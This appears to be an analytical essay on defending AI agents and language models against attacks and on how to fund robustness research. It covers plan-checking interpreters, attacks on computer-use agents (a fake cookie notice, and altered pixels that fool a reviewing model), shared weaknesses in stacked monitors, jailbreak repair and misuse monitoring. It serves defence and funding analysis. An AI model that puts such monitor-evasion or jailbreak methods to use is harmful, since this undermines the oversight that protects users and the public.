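Garby and colleagues built an alternative to CaMeL whose interpreter comes with computer-checked proofs about how it tracks data. On the banking tasks, an agent based on it was about as useful as CaMeL run without its rules, and it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. The proofs make the interpreter more trustworthy, but they can't show that the rules are the right ones.

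*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks the whole plan before any of it runs. In one example, an agent may disconnect a computer from the network only after a security team approves. CaMeL alone would detect a missing approval only when the agent tried to disconnect the computer, perhaps at the end of a long investigation. *CaMeLoT* maps every path the plan could take and searches for one that reaches the disconnection without the approval. If it finds one, it sends that path to the planning model, which tries again. The map includes some paths that could never happen, so the system sometimes rejects a safe plan.

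### Harm through permitted actions

Agents that operate a computer by clicking on the screen are harder to isolate because they normally look at the screen before deciding each step. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write in advance what to do in each situation that might arise, such as a cookie notice covering the page. The plans averaged 213 lines of code and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about four branches for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo. With this design, leading models kept up to 57% of their usual performance.

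Attackers couldn't add steps to these plans, but they could influence which branch an agent took. In one attack, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice. The plan included a step for dealing with cookie notices, so the agent could click the advertisement and end up on the attacker's website. A rule against this is hard to write because the meaning of a click depends on what is on the screen.

Foerster and colleagues also tried two checks on the reading model. One compared its answers with the page's underlying code, and the other had a second model review them. They then designed attacks to get past each check. In one attack, altered pixels in an advertisement led the reading model to give the answer the reviewing model expected, so the picture, the code and the answer all looked legitimate.

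### What extra layers add

Such attacks matter for any plan that relies on several checks. If three checks each miss 10% of attacks, and their failures are independent, the share that gets past all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or 0.1%. If the same attacks fool all three, the share is 10%, and the extra checks add nothing.

A small overlap in what the checks miss removes most of the benefit of combining them. Suppose that 2% of attacks exploit a weakness that all three checks share, and that the other misses are independent. About 2.05% of attacks then get past all three, 20 times as many as with independent checks. Adding more checks with the same weakness cannot bring the figure below 2%.

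Real models share weaknesses. Gleave and colleagues warn that an input that fools one model often fools others. An attacker can also combine attacks on several models into a single input. The altered pictures that worked on both OpenFlamingo and LLaVA exploited a shared weakness, since both models use CLIP.

Checks of different kinds probably have fewer failures in common. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers gain from combining a probe with a separate classifier because the two tend to make different mistakes. Gleave and colleagues suggest combining tests of a model's behaviour with tools that inspect its internal workings, hoping that at least one will detect a problem. But a developer has to attack all the checks together to measure how often they fail at the same time, because their individual failure rates don't show this.

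Extra checks also inconvenience harmless users. If any one check can block a request, and each wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests, three independent checks will block about 3% of them.

### Less pressure on each judge

Helper models need protection during training too. Gleave and colleagues propose "fault tolerant alignment", meaning training methods that still work when the helpers have weaknesses.

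Developers could isolate helpers wherever training doesn't depend on them. For example, a tool that inspects the main system for hidden aims can run in a sealed environment. The main system should have no way to query the tool, and developers shouldn't use its findings for training.

When a helper has to supply the training signal, developers can limit how strongly they optimise for its scores. For example, they can train a model to imitate people, have it write N answers, and use the one that the judge scores highest. If the imitating model writes a certain kind of bad answer with probability p, then

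chance of using such an answer ≤ N × p

because the judge can't choose an answer that isn't among the N. If p is one in a million and N is 16, the chance is at most 16 in a million, even if the judge always gives that kind of answer a perfect score. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, and could eventually produce the bad answer every time.

The same limit applies to brilliant answers that people would rarely write, so the method also restricts how far the system can improve. Gleave and colleagues cite results by Gao and colleagues in which choosing the best of N answers worked about as well as reinforcement learning and changed the model less. A large N takes too much computation, so Gleave and colleagues suggest training a new model to reproduce the chosen answers directly.

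Gleave's idea of returning the main system to an earlier version and retraining it with the current judge would also make the judge's task easier, because the judge would only have to avoid falling for the same trick repeatedly, not resist every trick the first time. If the retrained system turns out very different from the previous one, the previous one may have been exploiting the older judge. Gleave and colleagues offered these ideas as research directions, so how well they work with highly capable systems is not yet known.

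### Repair after an attack

If some attacks will always succeed, safety depends heavily on how quickly a developer can block similar ones. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Rapid Response* with six known jailbreak strategies. For each, they took one successful example and had a language model attempt 1,000 variations on it. They then used these variations to retrain a model that screens incoming requests. New attacks that used the same strategies succeeded less than a 240th as often as before. Modified versions, such as the same trick with a different cipher, succeeded less than a 15th as often. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly.

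Much of the improvement came from the variations. When the researchers retrained the screening model on the original examples alone, about 12% of attacks still succeeded, compared with 1.3% when they used the variations. Peng and colleagues caution that attackers who know how the repair works might design new strategies around it. But leaving a defence unchanged is no safer. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) reports that attackers who revised their prompts after each failure defeated two fixed defences.

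A model in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) implies that a repair is far more useful if it stops a whole family of attacks. Suppose a system has 1,000 weaknesses, and each round of testing hits one of them at random. When k weaknesses remain, the average wait for the next new one is 1,000/k rounds. If each repair fixes one weakness, finding them all takes about 7,500 rounds on average, including 1,000 for the last one. If each repair fixes a family of 100, the developer needs only ten discoveries, which take about 29 rounds. This assumes every repair works.

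Repairs to ordinary software give reason to doubt that assumption. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) describes experiments in which AI agents took turns attacking and repairing programs. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender had changed the code. In one, the repair stopped the original attack, but the attacker read the new code and found a way round it. The rounds were not independent, because the same agents continued from one to the next. Companies also don't normally show attackers how they have repaired a model's safeguards. Still, a developer who tests a repair only against the original attack will learn little about whether it can stop the next attack.

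Sharing information about attacks helps defenders make repairs but can also spread the attacks. *What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied Tensor Trust, an online game in which players wrote instructions for a language model guarding a virtual bank account and tried to break into each other's accounts. Players could read every attack on their own account. Victims who returned within a week of a break-in changed their defence 78% of the time. Similar attacks then succeeded 24.5 percentage points less often against them, relative to other players.

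Victims also learned to attack from the attacks that beat them. Within a week, they had used 10% of these attacks on someone else, compared with 0.03% of similar attacks they had not received. Most of this reuse came from players who were already attacking others. Chen and colleagues suggest that security tools might describe the technique behind an attack without showing its full text.

### A safety case that expects a jailbreak

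A developer can also build the expectation of failure into a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes two forms. The developer can argue that the model isn't capable enough to do serious harm. If it is capable enough, the argument has to rely on safeguards.

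If the argument is that nobody can break the safeguards, a single universal jailbreak refutes it. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, wrote one that could survive such a jailbreak. It claims only that the product does not raise expected harm above a chosen threshold. For one kind of misuse, they estimate roughly

expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance of success × damage per success

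An AI assistant raises malicious users' chance of success by saving them time. Safeguards reduce that saving because these users have to search for jailbreaks and replace banned accounts. If an assistant saves someone 100 hours but getting past its safeguards takes 150, that person would do better without it. Testers measure how long the safeguards delay people, and the developer uses the result to estimate the harm.

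Clymer and colleagues then simulate a universal jailbreak that suddenly makes all the safeguards useless. Harm doesn't jump at once, because the amateurs in their example need weeks or months to complete an attempt. With their illustrative numbers, expected harm passes the threshold three months after the jailbreak appears. The developer promises to correct the problem within one month of identifying the growing risk, by restricting access to the model if nothing else works. The product therefore stays below the threshold if

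time to notice + time to correct < time until harm passes the threshold

which leaves two months to notice. To notice in time, the developer keeps testers working after release, pays rewards for jailbreaks, and watches social media and black markets for new ones.

A developer that assumes a determined attacker will succeed no longer has to show before release that no jailbreak exists. But it does need evidence that it would notice a jailbreak quickly and withdraw the product, even a profitable one. Its willingness to do that is hard to demonstrate in advance. Anthropic's Fable 5 became unavailable for weeks after a jailbreak in 2026, but that followed government export controls, so it doesn't show that a developer would withdraw a product voluntarily. If anyone can download the model, the developer can't withdraw it.

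The example covers only amateurs with less than $30,000 to spend. A government could find a jailbreak and keep it secret, so that the developer didn't notice until it was too late. The argument also fails if a few answers can cause great harm, and Clymer and colleagues leave fast-acting threats as an open question. Peng and colleagues expect rapid response to work best when each failure does little damage.

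In those cases a developer may have to withhold the dangerous capability or give it only to people it has vetted. David C gives organisations similar advice about prompt injection, saying that a language model may be a poor choice for a system that can't tolerate the risk that remains after every precaution.

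## Whether robustness research deserves scarce safety money and people

A funder can pay researchers to make models harder to fool, or to limit the damage when someone fools them. Grantmakers often compare such options by importance (how much good a solution would do), tractability (how much progress extra work would bring) and neglectedness (how little others are doing). The dispute about scale mostly affects neglectedness, because funders don't need to pay for work on a problem that bigger models or AI companies will solve anyway.

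### What a grant adds

Let q be the probability that somebody solves robustness in time without the grant, and r the probability that the funded project would solve it. If the two are independent, then

added chance of a solution = (1 − q) × r

because the project makes a difference only if everyone else fails. Suppose a solution is worth $10 billion and a $50 million grant has a 2% chance of producing one. If q is 20%, the estimate that Gleave and colleagues gave for a solution before transformative AI, the grant adds 1.6 percentage points, worth $160 million. If q is 90%, the same grant adds 0.2 points. That is worth $20 million, which is less than the grant costs.

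Someone who expects industry to solve the problem eventually can still use a low q, because the solution may come too late. In that case, work that brought the solution forward by a few years could be very valuable.

Crowding lowers r. As a rough model, suppose progress grows with the logarithm of total spending. An extra $10 million raises the logarithm by 0.01 in a field that has already spent $1 billion, and by 0.41, about 40 times as much, in a field that has spent $20 million. The smaller field is the better choice unless the larger one is far more important or tractable.

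### Reasons to pay for it

Hendrycks and colleagues argue for starting safety research early, citing the internet as a warning. Its designers built it as an academic tool without security in mind, and after decades of patches it is still only partly protected. They add that regulators can set stricter standards once researchers have developed methods that meet them. Both arguments apply equally to the other problems they list, such as monitoring, so they support safety research in general more than robustness in particular.

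Aidan O'Gara made a more specific case in *Adversarial Robustness Could Help Prevent Catastrophic Misuse* (2023). Safety researchers had mostly discussed robustness as a problem for helper models, but O'Gara pointed out that people could also use jailbroken models to make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Students in a class at MIT had already used a jailbreak to get chatbots to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour, although the models of 2023 lacked key information. O'Gara also argued that imperfect defences are worth having because most people can't invent a new attack.

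The argument depends on the most dangerous models being available only through a company's service. Refusals don't prevent misuse of a model that people can download and retrain. If downloadable models stay months behind the best closed ones, and nobody withholds them, robust refusals would delay wide access to a dangerous capability by only a few months. That delay is still valuable if others use it to prepare.

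A large research field can also neglect the attackers who matter most. *Ares* (2022), which presents a simulated contest between attackers and defenders, argues that the threat models in most earlier work gave practitioners little reason to worry. DARPA, the US military's research agency, notes that researchers have mostly demonstrated attacks in laboratories, with full control of the data and access to the AI's inner workings. Such results may not show how well the attacks would work in a military operation. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a copyright filter, which has to catch rotated or distorted images as well as images with tiny pixel changes.

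### Reasons to spend the money elsewhere

In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Nicholas Carlini, who has broken many published defences, warned alignment researchers that his field had produced more than nine thousand papers in ten years but made very limited progress on defending models against small changes to images. He advised them to choose problems they could solve without also solving adversarial examples.

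This is strong evidence against paying for another defence of small images, but weaker evidence about deployed language models. A company can ban users and fix weaknesses, and the image researchers made their task harder by giving the attacker full access to the model. Carlini agreed, when asked, that text might be easier to defend because it offers far fewer possible inputs.

Commercial incentives are another reason for safety funders to hold back on robustness research. An assistant that forwards its user's email to a stranger is bad for business, so companies have a strong motive to fix prompt injection. The falling attack rates that Anthropic reports are consistent with this. The motive is weaker when the harm falls on people who aren't customers, as in a biological attack. Some companies pay for protection against that too, as Anthropic does with its classifiers, but funders have less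 reason to count on it.

Other measures may also reduce the need for robust models. Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, written in reply to O'Gara, proposes removing biology from the main model's training data and offering a separate biology model only to customers who prove their identity. Several AI monitors would look for suspicious requests, and experts would check the most suspicious 0.1%. The company would ban anyone it caught and report them to the police. If a plot needs 100 requests and the system catches each with a probability of only 5%, the chance of catching the plotter is

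1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 99.4%

The monitors therefore wouldn't need to be more robust than the models of 2023. But if the plot needed only five answers, the chance of catching the plotter would fall to 23%. The calculation also assumes that each request has an independent chance of being caught. A plotter who finds a disguise that fools the monitors every time could send all 100 requests without being caught. Redwood Research hopes that early bans would stop people from practising until they found one, and proposes hiring biologists and language-model experts to test this.

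Gleave and colleagues reached a similar view of priorities in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (March 2023). They called robustness research relatively crowded, with uncertain prospects, and advised people to choose projects selectively. They were more excited about fault-tolerant methods, which they considered highly neglected and plausibly tractable. Several groups have since built agents that limit what a fooled model can do, so that part of the work is less neglected now. Much less is known about the paper's proposals for training.

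### A test of what scale already provides

Funders can estimate part of q by checking whether more capable models already do better on a safety test. Ren, Basart and colleagues did this for many common tests in *Safetywashing* (2024). The title refers to presenting ordinary capability gains as safety progress.

They took the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning, and combined them into one score:

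capabilities score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Here each z is a model's result on one test, rescaled so that all the tests have the same average and spread. The weights w make the models' scores differ as much as possible. This single score captured 71% of the variation in the results. Ren and colleagues then measured how closely the models' ranking by capability matched their ranking on each safety test. A correlation of 100% means the same order, and −100% means the reverse. They counted anything below 40% as low. For image classifiers, they measured capability by accuracy on ImageNet.

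| Robustness test | What the model faces | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI | Questions that people wrote to fool older models | 81.5% |
| AdvGLUE | Text altered to fool older models | 65.5% |
| AdvGLUE++ | Text altered with stronger attacks | 45.8% |
| Human jailbreaks | Jailbreak templates collected from the internet | −31.4% |
| TAP | Jailbreaks that another model writes and refines | −42.8% |
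| GCG | Gradient-guided strings added to a request | −28.4% |
| ImageNet-A | Unaltered photographs that classifiers find hard | 97.9% |
| PGD on ImageNet | Gradient-guided changes to pixels | −41.8% |

The next generation of models will probably do better on ANLI and ImageNet-A even without dedicated funding, but funders can't assume the same for resistance to jailbreaks or to images deliberately altered to fool a model. Other experiments have also found this difference between unusual inputs and deliberate attacks.

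The negative figures don't show that capability makes models easier to break. With 26 models, chance could easily produce a correlation between about −39% and 39%, and only the TAP result lies outside that range. The models also came from companies that had put different amounts of work into safety training, which could hide a benefit from capability. All the classifiers in the image tests had received adversarial training, so the last row doesn't show how scale affects robustness without it.

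Ren and colleagues advise researchers to leave problems that scale is likely to solve and work on those that will persist. They would also move effort away from robustness if a widely used defence began to make it rise with capability. Funders should therefore recheck the correlation between robustness and capability as models change, and the 2024 results already come from models several generations old. A low correlation doesn't show that a problem is tractable, or even that the benchmark measures anything useful.

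The study also found that more capable models contained much more information that could help someone build a biological weapon, with a correlation of 87.5%, but they weren't correspondingly more resistant to jailbreaks. If both patterns continue, each successful jailbreak will do more harm, and research to prevent jailbreaks will become more important even if it gets no easier.

### Whether anyone can tell that a project worked

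A grant for a new defence is a poor investment if nobody can tell whether the defence works. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that defences have become harder to evaluate with language models. For image classifiers, researchers could state exactly what the attacker might change and what counted as an error. For language models, there is no exact definition of a "harmful" answer. Researchers cannot even count every prompt that produces harmful text as an attack, because a user can paste in harmful text and ask the model to repeat it, and learn nothing new.

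Finding the worst case is harder too. Automated attacks on image classifiers used to outperform people, but Rando and colleagues report that human experts still found the strongest attacks on language models. Researchers usually ask another AI model to judge whether an attack succeeded. A defence that filters answers with a similar model can score almost perfectly because the judge misses the same harmful answers as the filter. Companies also change their products without notice, so other researchers may be unable to repeat a result. Carlini, one of the paper's four authors, had said in the talk that judging an image defence took two days, but that probably nobody knew how to judge one for a language model.

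Rando and colleagues warn that another decade of work may bring no meaningful progress. They also present the opposing view that the problems look harder because researchers have moved from toy problems to real ones. They answer the objection that newer models are harder to attack by saying that this is mostly progress on average cases and that worst-case security has barely improved. Their view of worst-case security now looks too pessimistic for the best-defended services, because AISI's experts took hours instead of minutes to break one of them.

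Rando and colleagues recommend that a paper state whether it aims to expose a real danger or to advance scientific understanding. For the second aim, they want narrow problems with exact definitions. Some tests of agents meet this demand as well as the call for more realistic attackers, though the two seem to conflict. If an attacker tries to make an agent send money from a simulated bank account, researchers only have to check the account to see whether the attack worked. Rando and colleagues agree that success is often clear in prompt injection, although realistic simulations are expensive to build. But companies have a stronger reason to fix prompt injection themselves than any other robustness problem, so safety funding may add less there.

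### Where the money goes

Philanthropic funding for AI safety has grown quickly. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the foundation, formerly called Open Philanthropy, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. Its technical safety team alone made more than $150 million in grants in 2025, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*. The foundation's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research, though $52 million of it depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the work needs.

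These totals don't show how much went to robustness. A better guide is Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research*, which offered about $40 million in early 2025 for work in 21 areas. Five of these areas came under adversarial machine learning, and the foundation marked four of the five as favourites. Two of the favourites, jailbreaks and alternatives to adversarial training, are close to robustness research as usually understood. Research in the other two tests whether developers can control a misaligned model and whether safety training removes deliberately planted behaviour. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports that FAR.AI, where Gleave works, secured that sum from several funders in 2025 for its research and other programmes.

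Public research grants have been much smaller. In June 2024 the US National Science Foundation announced $10.9 million for 11 projects on safe learning systems, or about $1 million each (Cooper, 2024). Open Philanthropy had given the programme $5 million, so the money was not all public. DARPA's SABER programme, which develops ways to test the security of battlefield AI, gave BAE Systems a $3.9 million contract, according to Military Aerospace's *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026).

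The US government has since made robustness an explicit priority. Its AI Action Plan, quoted in a report on AI Forge by DARPA (2026), calls for a programme on interpretability, control and adversarial robustness. Granted AI, a site that lists grants, expected awards of about $750,000 to $3 million for university projects lasting up to a year. A year is enough to test a defence but leaves little time to see whether it withstands new attacks. In Britain, AISI has offered grants for systemic AI safety, paid bounties for new evaluations and run a programme for academics.

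AI companies' own spending matters most for estimating q, but they rarely publish it. A funder can only infer it from what the companies release and how well their products withstand outside testing.

People now seem scarcer than money. Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and that a shortage of its own staff is the main limit on what it can achieve. Manifund, which gives individual experts budgets to make small grants, expects a lot of money from people at Anthropic and OpenAI but sees too few good opportunities to spend it on. Funders should therefore consider what a project's researchers would otherwise be doing. Someone skilled at breaking image defences could instead test the monitors that watch a company's AI agents. A project that mainly needs computing power, such as an automated search for attacks, takes fewer researchers away from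 other work.

### What to fund under each view of scale

The best projects depend on which claim about scale is right:

| If this is true | Worth funding | Poor use of money |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scaling makes models robust | Temporary protection for systems already in use | New defences for small models |
| Scale makes defences work better | Defences tested at several model sizes, and computing power for academics to do this | Defences that help less as models grow |
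| Companies will solve it for profit | Protection against harm to outsiders, and independent testing | Routine prompt-injection fixes for commercial products |
| Robustness stays out of reach | Fault-tolerant designs, limits on access, and biosecurity | Attempts to build a model that nobody can fool |

Fault-tolerant design is useful in every row, though least in the first, where it might be needed for only a few years. Even a model that nobody can fool will make ordinary mistakes, and limits on what it can do also reduce the harm from those mistakes. Independent attack teams are also useful in every row, because users need to know if a system is safe, regardless of whether its robustness came from scale, research or a company's own work.

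Measuring how robustness changes with scale is also worthwhile under every view, because it helps show which view is right. Gleave and colleagues suggested looking for weaknesses like KataGo's in the chess program Leela Chess Zero. They expected chess programs to be harder to exploit, so finding one there would be strong evidence that the problem is widespread. They also proposed attacking game-playing systems trained by other methods, to see whether the weakness comes from self-play.

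Such studies can pay for themselves by preventing wasted grants. Suppose a funder plans to spend $100 million on defences and thinks there is a 30% chance that scale will make them unnecessary. If that is so, a $2 million study has a 10% chance of showing it convincingly. The expected saving is

0.3 × 0.1 × $100 million = $3 million

which is more than the study costs. But the study saves nothing if the funder would pay for the defences whatever it found, so the funder should decide beforehand which results would change the budget.
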